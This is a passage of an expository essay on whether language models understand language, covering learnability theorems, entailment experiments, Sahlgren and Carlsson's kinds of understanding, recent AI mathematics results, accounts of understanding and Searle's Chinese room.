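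The definition of emulation is also strict about timing. If δ could ask the oracle one question once it had n, it would always be right. A learner that could revise its guess could start with infinity and, if a test failed, switch to the number at which it failed. It would eventually reach the right m in every language of the family, though it might never be able to confirm it. E. Mark Gold's 1967 model of language learning uses this kind of standard, in which a learner succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on the right answer.

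### From invented languages to English

Theorem 2 shows that no learner can succeed on some family of languages, but most languages could still be easy to learn. The theorem also counts a single mistake as failure. Few people have learned English by that standard, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that later work should tolerate some errors. Their denotations depend only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" must refer to the same dog whatever is happening outside the conversation. Merrill and colleagues expect learning to be harder without this restriction.

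They state that they "do not prove anything about natural languages", though they think a similar result probably holds for them. One of their appendices gives a better reason for caution about web text than the theorem does. It covers text by many authors with different beliefs, where the oracle answers yes if any one author would regard two statements as equivalent. Suppose one author thinks that the bridge and the ferry are both closed, while another thinks that only the ferry is open. The first author regards "the bridge is open" and "the ferry is open" as equivalent, since both seem false, so the oracle answers yes. It would give the same answer if both authors thought the bridge and the ferry were closed. Even infinitely many such answers would not be enough to determine which statements at least one author believes.

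Theorem 1 does not cover English, because English is not strongly transparent. Wu and colleagues prove this using sentences about belief. Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, yet "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. If every expression had the same value in every context, swapping the names could not change whether the sentence is true.

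A language that is not strongly transparent can still be learnable. Wu and colleagues made meaning in their logical language depend on context by letting a negation in one part of an expression reverse the meaning of T or F in another. The GPT-2-sized model's average accuracy fell from 97% to 91%, though it varied widely with how the question was posed. The accuracy of a model trained to fill in hidden symbols, as BERT was, fell from 95% to chance. Wu and colleagues also found no sign that the largest GPT-2 and BERT models represented the Superman distinction, but those models date from 2018 and 2019.

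### Entailment from what people leave unsaid

Text contains traces of meaning besides assertions. After writing "I have two cats", people rarely add "I don't have a cat", which would contradict it, or "I have a cat", which would be pointless. They may well add "One is orange". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used this habit to infer from the probabilities of texts whether a sentence x entails a sentence y, that is, whether y is true whenever x is.

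They assume speakers who follow a simple version of the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Such speakers prefer sentences that give the listener more information and take less effort to say. After saying x, a speaker with beliefs w says y with probability proportional to exp(i(y | x, w) − c(y)), where i is the information y adds and c is the effort of saying it. A sentence that adds no information has i = 0, so these speakers have no reason to repeat themselves.

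Write p(xy) for the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y, and p(x$) for one that ends after x. The result is that x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The right-hand side measures how likely a speaker is to say y twice, compared with stopping after the first time. The repetition adds no information. If "I have a cat" is exactly as unlikely after "I have two cats", it adds no information there either, so "I have two cats" must entail it. "One is orange" adds information, which raises the left-hand side.

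This equation later had to be corrected. The two sides are equal if x entails y, but they can also be equal when y almost contradicts x, because the few situations in which y is true and very informative can balance the many in which it is false.

The equation also requires an ideal language model, one that gives every text its true probability. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated how much training text would be needed to approximate these probabilities closely enough by counting how often texts occur. Four-word sentences would require about 10^10 training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and ten-word sentences about 10^17. A model that generalises could need less, but ordinary training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate, since people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row.

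A more general theorem in the same paper drops the assumptions about speakers. It shows that the true probabilities of texts determine which sentences entail which, as long as any two candidate accounts of entailment would give some text different probabilities. This bears on the 2020 argument that form carries too little information to teach meaning. If differences in meaning always affect what people write, an ideal model would have all the information about relations between sentences. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for extracting that information, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out.

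### The equation tried on real models

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the equation to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), using standard datasets of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They took the logarithm of each side and subtracted the right from the left. In theory, the difference should be about zero when the first sentence entails the second, and higher when the second adds information.

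The scores separated the two groups well above chance, but in the wrong direction. Entailed sentences scored higher than the others, which means that the models assigned them a higher probability as continuations, while the theory predicted a lower one. The reversed test worked better for models that predicted text better, and it improved during one model's training. For sentences where entailment depended on "and" and "or", the original direction worked better.

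Merrill, Wu and colleagues doubted the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. They searched books, news, reviews and Wikipedia for sentences that followed from the five before them, and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% did, depending on the source. By their rough estimate, speakers who avoid redundancy would produce about one such sentence in 100,000. People repeat things for emphasis, like the reviewer whose beer came with a lemon in it ("Not an orange- a lemon"). They also sum up, as when a long complaint about watery oysters ends by calling them disappointing.

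Repetition does not seem to explain the reversal. The team adjusted the test for speakers who repeat themselves in case a listener misses something, but it still came out reversed. They prefer the explanation that people give reasons first, which makes the conclusion that follows easier to take in. They acknowledge that this does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently, and that errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal.

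The experiment therefore refutes the 2022 account of speakers but supports the broader idea that models learn something about entailment by predicting text. How much they learn is hard to say. Merrill, Wu and colleagues checked that sentence length alone did not explain the scores, but an entailed sentence also tends to share words and a topic with the sentence before it, which could make it a likely continuation whether or not a model has learned entailment.

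### Proofs from 2025 and 2026

More recent theorems also depend heavily on their assumptions. *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (2025) proves that a purely symbolic system cannot ground its own symbols, but it defines such a system as one that starts with no grounded symbols. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reaches a hopeful conclusion by assuming that hidden concepts generate the text and that, given those concepts, earlier words have no further effect on the next one. If the possible next words also differ enough in what they reveal about the concepts, the representations of an ideal next-word predictor are mathematically related to the probabilities of the concepts. Real text may not be generated this way, since grammar alone makes the next word depend on the words before it.

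Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, return to communicative intent, which the 2021 theorems had mostly set aside. In their notation, M is what the speaker means, U is the utterance and C is the context. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which is zero when the answer is certain and grows as more answers remain likely. The uncertainty about M that remains after hearing U has two parts:

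H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part would remain even for a listener who knew the context. The second is what the context would clear up. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of guessing the right one from the utterance can be no higher than

1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The limit holds for any way of representing the utterance, including that of a perfect learner with infinite data.

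Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell tried to recover the right pronoun from the internal activity of six models, using about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth of which lacked the pronoun. They calculated that accuracy could not exceed about 93%, and no model exceeded that limit. None did much better than the 85% achieved by using the pronoun when it was present and otherwise guessing "I". Three of the models had also trained on images, which made little difference.

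The theorem is sound, but the paper's title overstates it. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, so their limit applies to a listener who gets only one line. A native Mandarin speaker given a single subtitle would face the same limit. Language models normally receive the preceding text as well, and Cheng and Cotterell leave the limits for that case to future work.

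## The proposal to ask to what extent and in which way

Each of these theorems concerns one narrow ability, such as telling which expressions have the same value or guessing a missing pronoun. A system could be excellent at the first and poor at the second. If someone who knew this still asked whether the system understands, it would be hard to say what more they wanted to know. Sahlgren and Carlsson had already argued that this is a bad question. In the version of their paper published in September 2021, they write that instead of asking for a yes or no, "we should ask to what extent, and in which way, a model understands". The preprint of February 2021 lacks that sentence but contains most of the reasoning behind it.

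### Why a yes or no is the wrong kind of answer

People use language to name objects, answer questions, follow instructions, argue and negotiate. Sahlgren and Carlsson see nothing that all these activities have in common. They take the idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared uses of language to games. Chess and football both have winners, and football and bouncing a ball against a wall both involve a ball, but no single feature is common to everything people call a game. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance, because relatives can look alike without all having the same nose.

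People's language skills are also uneven. A fluent native speaker may not understand the vocabulary used in a specialised shop, and two people who can both argue rarely argue equally well. Language examiners therefore test vocabulary, reading, conversation and translation separately, and report a score for each. As far as anyone knows, no person has every linguistic skill. Sahlgren and Carlsson think we should judge models in the same way, and expect them to be good at different things.

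It is less clear that their opponents commit the singleton fallacy of treating understanding as one uniform thing. In the preprint, Sahlgren and Carlsson call Bender and Koller's definition of understanding "a clear instance" of the fallacy. In the published version, they call the same definition "admirably clear and concise" and direct the charge at Bender and Koller's appeals to "actual meaning" instead. The change was sensible, because stipulating a meaning for a word does not imply that the word has no other meanings.

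The argument also has a gap, because a word can cover many things that all depend on one ingredient. Baking, frying and boiling are different ways of cooking, for example, but they all need heat. A critic can accept that there are many kinds of understanding and still hold that all of them require some contact with the world. So the new question does not favour either side. Bender and Koller could answer that a text-only model has mastered form to a great extent but cannot retrieve intents at all.

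### Four kinds of understanding and a shout of "door!"

Sahlgren and Carlsson distinguish three kinds of understanding, which they describe as traditional in the philosophy of language. Someone with structural understanding of an expression can use it to produce coherent language. Someone with referential understanding can identify, and perhaps picture, the things and situations it is about. Someone with social understanding can interpret what other people intend by it. The preprint adds a possible fourth kind, performative understanding, the ability to carry out, or at least attempt, the action mentioned. The published version omits this fourth kind without comment.

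The preprint also gives the example of someone who approaches a door carrying a heavy stack of boxes, looks at a bystander and calls out "door!"

| Kind of understanding | What success looks like | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The bystander can use "door" correctly in sentences and replace it with a similar word where one fits | The bystander produces sentences such as "She drank the door" |
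| Referential | The bystander can point to the door or pick it out in a photograph | The bystander points to the window |
| Social | The bystander realises that the speaker needs help | The bystander replies "Yes, it is" |
| Performative | The bystander opens the door, or pushes it and finds it locked | The bystander has no idea how to go about opening it |

Someone who replies "Yes, it is" may be pointing at the right door, so referential understanding can be perfect while social understanding fails. Sahlgren and Carlsson also imagine a bystander who misreads the request but understands the need and offers to take the boxes. Even social understanding therefore has no single criterion for success.

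Performative understanding is an awkward addition to the list. "Door!" names an object, and the bystander has to work out what the speaker wants before there is any action to carry out. The preprint's other example does mention an action: "perform a backflip and land in a split". A person might respond by writing a sensible essay about acrobatics, pointing to a gymnast doing the move, or trying it and falling over, and Sahlgren and Carlsson count all of these as possible signs of understanding. But a retired gymnast who can no longer do a backflip still understands the instruction. Knowing what would count as doing it seems to matter more than being able to do it. Someone who swears and leaves the room seems not to have understood, unless the speaker meant the instruction as an insult.

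Sahlgren and Carlsson hold that a model trained on text alone has only structural understanding. A model also trained on images gains what they would call visual understanding, though they hesitate to call it referential. They concede that no language model could, by itself, understand instructions in the sense of acting on them in the world. Their example of a system that could is an android doorman, which combines a model trained on text and images with a body that can open doors, carry packages and call the elevator. When someone with a stack of boxes shouts "door!", the android uses the sight of the boxes to classify the shout as a request for help rather than a vocabulary lesson. Sahlgren and Carlsson would find it strange to deny that the android understood. Within its lobby it would show all four kinds of understanding, though it might be helpless anywhere else.

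### How the kinds relate to the World Scopes

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, one of the two critiques that Sahlgren and Carlsson were answering, classify learners by how much of the world they have access to. They define five levels, which they call World Scopes:

1. a limited collection of text
2. the text of the internet
3. perception, such as sight and hearing
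4. embodiment, where the learner acts and observes the results
5. social life

In 2020, "Experience Grounds Language" placed most research on language at the second of its five levels and set conditions for the upper three. A learner is not at level 3 if it can do its task without perceiving anything, and not at level 4 if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. It is not at level 5 unless it has to cooperate with a person to achieve its goals.

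Bisk and colleagues illustrate the first four levels by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. From a small collection of text, a learner might learn little more than that people can hold these objects. It may also learn from the internet that oranges and baseballs roll, and from sight how easily each object deforms. They think that only a learner that handles the objects will fully appreciate that an orange resembles a baseball in weight and texture but a banana in having a peel. For the social level, they use the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of the word "BULL" written on a fence, from which a walker infers that there is a dangerous animal on the other side.

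Sahlgren and Carlsson match levels 1 to 3 with structural understanding, level 4 with referential and level 5 with social. They call the match approximate, and it is quite loose. Level 3 is perception, so a system that picks out the door in a photograph would have only structural understanding on this mapping, even though picking things out is what they mean by referential understanding.

The two schemes also classify different things: World Scopes classify the sources of a learner's information, while kinds of understanding classify what the learner can do. Bisk and colleagues expected that a learner that could watch but not act would probably be unable to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown one. But a person who has never thrown a plate can learn the answer from a book by someone who has. We therefore have to test abilities directly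 to find out which ones a learner can get from reading.

### Many scales and no overall one

Sahlgren and Carlsson call linguistic proficiency "a continuous scale", but they also deny that there is any single scale of understanding. The two claims are compatible if the answer to their question is a profile, a list of separate scores. Suppose one system scores 90 for structural, 20 for referential and 40 for social understanding, and another scores 60, 70 and 40. Each score has a place on its own scale, but neither system understands more overall, because the first has the higher structural score and the second has the higher referential score. One system would clearly understand more only if it scored at least as high on everything and higher on something.

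Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how much each score counts. If all three count equally, the second system scores higher, at about 57 to 50. If structural understanding counts for 80% and the others for 10% each, the first scores higher, at 78 to 59. A publisher looking for a copy editor and a firm looking for a warehouse robot would reasonably choose different weights.

A yes-or-no question makes sense again once someone has a purpose. For example, a university that requires a minimum score in English divides its applicants into those who pass and those who fail. Someone can likewise ask whether a model understands English well enough to summarise medical records. Sahlgren and Carlsson's objection applies only to questions that leave out the purpose.

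A useful profile would also need many more than three or four entries. Sahlgren and Carlsson note that the models of their day handled negation badly while doing well on much else. A single score for structural understanding would hide this, repeating the singleton fallacy on a smaller scale. The list of kinds also has gaps. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a survey of the dispute, reports the critics' example of the word "tickle", which people connect with a sensation that no language model has had. None of the four kinds covers this. Sahlgren and Carlsson deliberately stay out of the debate about subjective experience, so their scheme doesn't help a critic who thinks experience is what matters.

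### Whether the critics are dualists

Sahlgren and Carlsson's charge of dualism, that the critics place meaning in a private mental realm, was already doubtful against Bender and Koller. It fits Bisk and colleagues even less well, because they ask for a connection to objects, bodies and other people. Sahlgren and Carlsson's own notion of referential understanding also requires a system to identify things in the world, so if asking for a link to something outside language were dualism, they would be dualists too.

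The charge does fit a critic who accepts that a system matches people in every ability and every inner working, but still denies that it understands. Sahlgren and Carlsson reply that a difference with no effect on behaviour "need not concern us". But most critics make the less mysterious claim that two systems may work differently inside even if they have behaved alike on every test so far, and that the next test may reveal the difference.

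Mitchell and Krakauer describe such a case, in which BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning. One item gave the argument that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose whether "grand theft auto is a felony" or "grand theft auto is not a felony" was consistent with that argument. Researchers later found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove these patterns, BERT's performance dropped to roughly the level of guessing. A critic who had said earlier that BERT did not "really" understand the arguments would have been right, and would not have needed to appeal to a mental realm to explain why.

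### Whether structural knowledge deserves the name

If producing coherent sentences is a kind of understanding, every fluent text generator understands, and the claim that language models understand becomes true but uninformative. Sahlgren and Carlsson see no theoretical reason why structural knowledge should not count as understanding. But the program in the proof of Theorem 1, which represents each sum by the position of a matching string in a list, gets every equality right. It would score perfectly on structural understanding of which sums are equal, yet most people would hesitate to say that it understands addition. To account for that hesitation, Sahlgren and Carlsson would need to add a condition about how a system reaches its answers, and they do not provide one.

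A better argument for the name is that people already use "understand" this way about each other. Lenci (2023), in *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*, borrows the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, knowing how words relate to other words, and referential competence, the ability to relate words to the world. Many people know that an aardvark is a nocturnal African mammal but could not point one out. Others can recognise a kangaroo without knowing that it is a marsupial or has anything to do with Australia. It would be harsh to say that the first group has no understanding of "aardvark". However, those people have seen plenty of other mammals, and lacking referential competence for one word is very different from lacking it for all words.

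Lenci, who wrote the textbook on distributional semantics with Sahlgren, doubted that the models of early 2023 had even inferential competence. He told GPT-3 about a 60-year-old tree that had been 180 cm tall the year before and had since grown 20 cm. GPT-3 correctly gave its height as 200 cm, but it gave the same answer for a 60-year-old man with the same measurements, although men of 60 don't grow. In another conversation, GPT-3 stated that tobacco reached Europe with Columbus. When Lenci asked what Cicero smoked, it replied that smoking was not common in Cicero's lifetime, but added that he had written extensively about the dangers of tobacco. Lenci got similar answers on most attempts. He concluded that the model had a vast number of associations but no organised "theories" of the world from which to draw inferences.

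These errors are poor evidence about the systems of 2026, but they do show that coherent output is too low a standard, because the sentences about Cicero are good English and fit together on the surface. "Structural understanding" is a more fitting term if it includes knowing what follows from what and staying consistent with that from one sentence to the next.

It also helps to keep the adjective in a claim such as "the model has structural understanding of English", because someone who hears only that the model understands English may assume it has all the other kinds of understanding as well. Sahlgren and Carlsson do not always follow their own advice. They predict that as systems become more complex, users will have "no choice" but to explain the systems' behaviour in terms of intentions and understanding, and that the question of "true" understanding will then become redundant. But a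 hospital thinking of letting a system advise patients still has good reason to ask what kind of understanding it has.

### The challenge to the critics

Sahlgren and Carlsson end by asking whether anything people can do with language requires "real" rather than structural understanding. They believe the burden of proof lies with the critics, but that depends on the claim. Anyone who says that text can never teach meaning has to argue for it, and so does anyone who says that a product understands its users.

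The challenge is easy to meet if taken literally, because nobody can point to the door without referential understanding. Sahlgren and Carlsson could reply that this is a different kind of understanding. The challenge is harder when a task's input and output are both text. A critic then has to name something that a system could not write, however well it had learned the structure of language. Bender and Koller named simple addition, but a text predictor got it right within weeks. Original mathematics might have seemed a much safer choice.

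In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture about a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A cleverly scaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, and the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The model proved that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. It was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics.

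*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a simplified version of the proof. The proof treats each point as a complex number, so two points form a unit pair exactly when their difference has size 1. The older grid comes from numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with a series of ever larger number systems. If f measures the size of a system, the resulting arrangement has at most A^f points and at least B^f/2 unit pairs, where A and B are constants and B is larger than A. The number of unit pairs among n points therefore grows at least as fast as n raised to the power log B / log A. In the simplified proof this exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper, has shown that this excess, δ,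 can be as large as 0.014.

The number theorist Arul Shankar, another of the nine, said the proof shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". More famous results followed. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a central problem about prime numbers. The formal proof has 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean.

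A critic can reply that mathematics is the best possible case for a system that has only form. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B". A program can check such a sequence without information about what the symbols stand for. This reply limits what one can infer from the results, since proving theorems does not help anyone recognise a door. But a critic who calls all of mathematics mere form can no longer use addition, as Bender and Koller did, as an example of something beyond form. Hilbert's definition also explains only how to check a proof, not how to find one among the endless sequences that lead nowhere.

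Another reply is that the model only recombined what others had discovered. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing mathematical tools, although applying them to this problem seems to have been new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Alon and colleagues also found its argument more subtle than necessary, because it controlled the behaviour of several prime numbers when one would have been enough. But human mathematicians also work mostly with existing tools, and seeing that a tool from one field will solve a problem in another is a large part of what people mean by understanding mathematics.

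De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof in the full sense gives people insight they can share, whereas a machine can check a formal proof that nobody can understand. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." This is a serious complaint about a proof 17 million lines long, but it concerns what readers gain from the proof, not what the system that found it understood. It applies much less to the unit distance proof, because mathematicians were able to digest and simplify the argument. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asked whether they now understand discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes".

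The results therefore justify a very high score for drawing conclusions within mathematics, but not higher scores for recognising doors or working out what people want. The unit distance model was also a reasoning model, with training beyond text prediction, so the results do not show how well it could have done if trained only to predict text.

### Kinds of ability and kinds of mechanism

Mitchell and Krakauer also conclude that there is more than one kind of understanding, but they distinguish the kinds by how a system works. In their account, people understand through concepts, which are compact mental models of what causes what. They compare this with astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses, and then to Newton's short explanation of planetary motion by gravity. Language models, they think, depend on statistical correlations at a scale that people can hardly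 imagine. They ask whether such models nevertheless form humanlike concepts, or whether enough correlations could produce the same abilities without such concepts. If correlations could do so, they wonder whether it would still make sense to call them shortcuts. They suggest that AI may have produced "new modes of understanding" that belong to "a larger zoo of related concepts".

This distinguishes systems by how they produce their responses, which Sahlgren and Carlsson's kinds do not. Two androids might respond to "door!" equally well, one using a compact model of boxes, hands and doors, and the other an enormous store of correlations. They would get the same scores until they met a situation that the correlations did not cover. But Mitchell and Krakauer's approach is harder to apply. *Understanding Understanding*, a 2024 paper that proposes its own framework, notes that their survey offers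 no definition of understanding and no way to evaluate it. The contrast between correlations and concepts may also be less sharp than it looks, because a compact model of causes can be the best way to predict what comes next.

Another response is that the two sides are mostly arguing about a word. *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute*, a short online post, separates four claims that people might have in mind when they say that a model understands something:

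- Its parameters contain a procedure that represents the thing.
- They contain a general reasoning ability powerful enough to model the thing along with much else.
- The model can also distinguish its representation from the world.
- It can also reason slowly and explicitly, as people do when a quick answer won't work.

The post's author thought the first claim was obviously true, would not have bet against the second, and doubted that the third or fourth was true yet. The doubt about explicit reasoning now looks out of date, given the reasoning models released since. The author admits to guessing what other people mean, but expects that evidence could in principle settle each claim once people stop confusing the claims with one another. Separating them is close to what Sahlgren and Carlsson advise, applied to what happens inside a model.

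But the dispute is about more than words, because people who accept Bender and Koller's definitions for the sake of argument can still disagree about what a learner could get from text. No list of scores can resolve a second disagreement, about what understanding is. Some philosophers hold that using language in the right way is all there is to understanding it, so the scores measure understanding itself. Others require the right internal representations, or a grasp of what would make sentences true, and for them the scores are at best evidence of understanding.

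## What understanding could consist in, and what makes it deeper

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues set out the main views of what understanding is, without choosing between them. They treat every claim of understanding as having the form "system S understands target T", and describe two core accounts of "understands" and two requirements that people might add to either.

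The question "Do language models understand language?" has the form "Does S understand T?" and leaves both S and T vague. T could be the meanings of words, English syntax or the use of "not", and a system may do well on one of these and badly on another. What "understands" means can also depend on T, since understanding a programming language may be quite unlike understanding a friend.

### Four levels of system

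Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone might specify S.

| Level | What counts as the system | A question at this level | A similar question about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A kind of technique or design, before anyone trains a particular model | Do language models understand language? | Do human beings understand language? |
| Trained | One finished model with fixed parameters | Does GPT-3.5 understand English? | Do the graduates of a certain language school understand English? |
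| Embedded | A trained model that can draw on outside resources while it works | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person guides it through the steps? | Do graduates understand logic when they have pencil and paper? |
| Distributed | The model and its resources as a single unit | Do GPT-4 and its user together understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

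The last two levels can involve the same model and user, but they differ in what we credit with understanding. If a user breaks a puzzle into five easy steps and the model solves each one, the pair may understand the puzzle although the model doesn't. Bender and Koller's argument covers every system that only predicts text, so it is about the base level.

Products can be hard to place in the table. Many pass a request to one of several models, and the user may not know which. Chen and colleagues accept that researchers may then have to judge the system at whatever level they can observe.

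### A table and a formula

Their main example compares two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of observed distances for certain times, such as one and two seconds. EQUATION uses the Newtonian formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is distance, t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. On one test, LOOK-UP is right 83% of the time and EQUATION 76%.

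For a fall of two seconds, EQUATION calculates 0.5 × 9.8 × 2² = 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which slows real objects slightly. Suppose a ball actually falls 19.2 metres in that time, and the test accepts only answers within 10 centimetres. LOOK-UP passes because the measured distance is in its table, while EQUATION fails. But for a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION calculates 30.6 metres, which is only a little too far, and LOOK-UP has no entry.

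On an ability-based account, understanding is the ability to do certain things, so whether a system understands depends on which things count. If the ability that matters is passing this test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But researchers usually want to learn about some wider ability from a test, and EQUATION is much better at predicting distances for times that nobody has measured. Its success might show that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum, and it is hard to say which.

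On a model-based account, understanding consists in having the right internal representations, procedures or other properties. EQUATION does better on this account because it contains the relation between time and distance, by which doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP contains this relation only implicitly, in the pattern of its entries. The philosopher James Woodward connects understanding with being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?" If g were 1.6, roughly its value on the Moon, the formula would give 3.2 metres for a two-second fall, while a table of falls on Earth would be of no use.

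The two accounts disagree more sharply if LOOK-UP gets a bigger table. With 60,000 entries, one for every thousandth of a second up to a minute, it could answer almost any practical question about falls of that kind. An ability-based account would then imply that LOOK-UP understands such falls at least as well as EQUATION does, because its measurements include the effect of air resistance. EQUATION could still count as understanding them better on a model-based account.

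Each account also has a weakness that the other helps to fix. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say that they understood it, so an internal model also has to guide what the person does. An account based on ability faces the problem that any system has answered only finitely many questions, and looking at how it produced those answers can help to predict how it will answer others. Chen and colleagues allow for hybrid accounts, which require both an ability and something internal. One is the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's proposal that understanding involves compression, meaning a compact representation from which one can recover useful information. EQUATION compresses LOOK-UP's 60,000 entries into one line but loses some accuracy. A hybrid of this sort is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by understanding.

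A formula that ignores air resistance is, strictly speaking, false of real falling objects. Some philosophers argue that false simplifications like this can help people understand. Others reply that any understanding they give comes from the parts that are accurate.

### Whether history matters

Some philosophers also require a system to have acquired its model or ability in the right way. Suppose an image classifier assigns a picture to "class 949". Tests can show which pictures it puts in that class, and a look inside can show which features it relies on. But to find out that class 949 is strawberries, one has to know what was in the training pictures and what the people who labelled them meant. (Philosophers have used a similar idea to explain how a word comes to refer to a particular thing.)

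In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex from many conversations. A different Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. The therapist seems to understand only its own patient, even though its internal model would fit either of them equally well.

This requirement does not clearly favour LOOK-UP or EQUATION. If people filled LOOK-UP's table by timing real falls, it has a direct link to those falls and may understand them, though it would hardly understand gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION's formula came from. If physicists worked it out from measurements, the link may support a broader claim about gravity. If a random program happened to generate it, someone who insists on history would have to deny that EQUATION understands anything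 about falling, however well it predicts. That is hard to accept when the target is a general pattern like gravity but easier when it is a particular person, which suggests that history matters more for some targets than for others.

The other requirement people sometimes add is conscious experience. It doesn't help us choose between LOOK-UP and EQUATION, since presumably neither is conscious, but it is relevant to the best-known argument against understanding in computers.

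### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass back based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions about it. He also answers questions about English stories. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's. But the Chinese story could be about a man who refused to pay for a burnt hamburger, and he would have no idea that it mentioned food.

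A computer running the same program would have nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that it would not understand the story either. He extends this conclusion to every program, arguing that a person could follow any set of formal rules without understanding what the symbols mean.

Searle agreed with critics that understanding comes in degrees and kinds. He said that he understood English, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. But he held that the computer's understanding was "zero", not partial. Someone can therefore follow Sahlgren and Carlsson's advice to ask to what extent a model understands and still conclude, like Searle, that it doesn't understand at all.

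The best-known objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't understand any either, because it would be just a part of the man.

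That conclusion does not follow. People can use the results of many processes in them without being able to report how those processes work. For example, the visual system judges distance partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes, even in people who know no geometry. If a memorised program did understand Chinese, the man who had memorised it might be unable to tell.

Searle considers a version of this objection in which the man contains one subsystem that understands English and another that understands Chinese. He replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this assumes that the Chinese subsystem knows nothing more, which is the point in dispute. Searle complains, with some justification, that his opponents also assume what they need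 to prove. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese does not settle whether the system understands it, but it gives no reason to think that the system does.

He also argues that the systems reply implies that his stomach understands things, since one can describe digestion as information processing. This is a weaker point, because a stomach can't answer questions about a story, and anyone who claimed to read answers in its contents would have to make them up.

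Someone with a model-based account will want to know whether the rules are a list of ready-made replies or build up a record of who ordered what and why he left. Searle thinks it makes no difference, since he could follow either set without understanding Chinese. But much of the argument's appeal comes from picturing a man who shuffles a manageable number of cards. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so at one multiplication a second, Searle would need about 3,000 years to produce a single token. Our impression of a man in a room is a poor guide to a process of that size. Size alone does not create understanding, but it is not obvious that many steps without understanding can never add up to it, since no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English.

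If the argument works, it applies to much more than text predictors. Some critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Searle replies that the man in the room would still just receive and send symbols, without knowing that some came from the camera and others moved the limbs. The same reply would apply to Sahlgren and Carlsson's android doorman. Searle thus rejects the idea that contact with the world supplies what a program lacks.

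Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as biological machines that do. He thinks understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and that something made of other materials could understand if it had equivalent powers. But he does not identify these powers, so his account gives no way to check whether a given machine has them.

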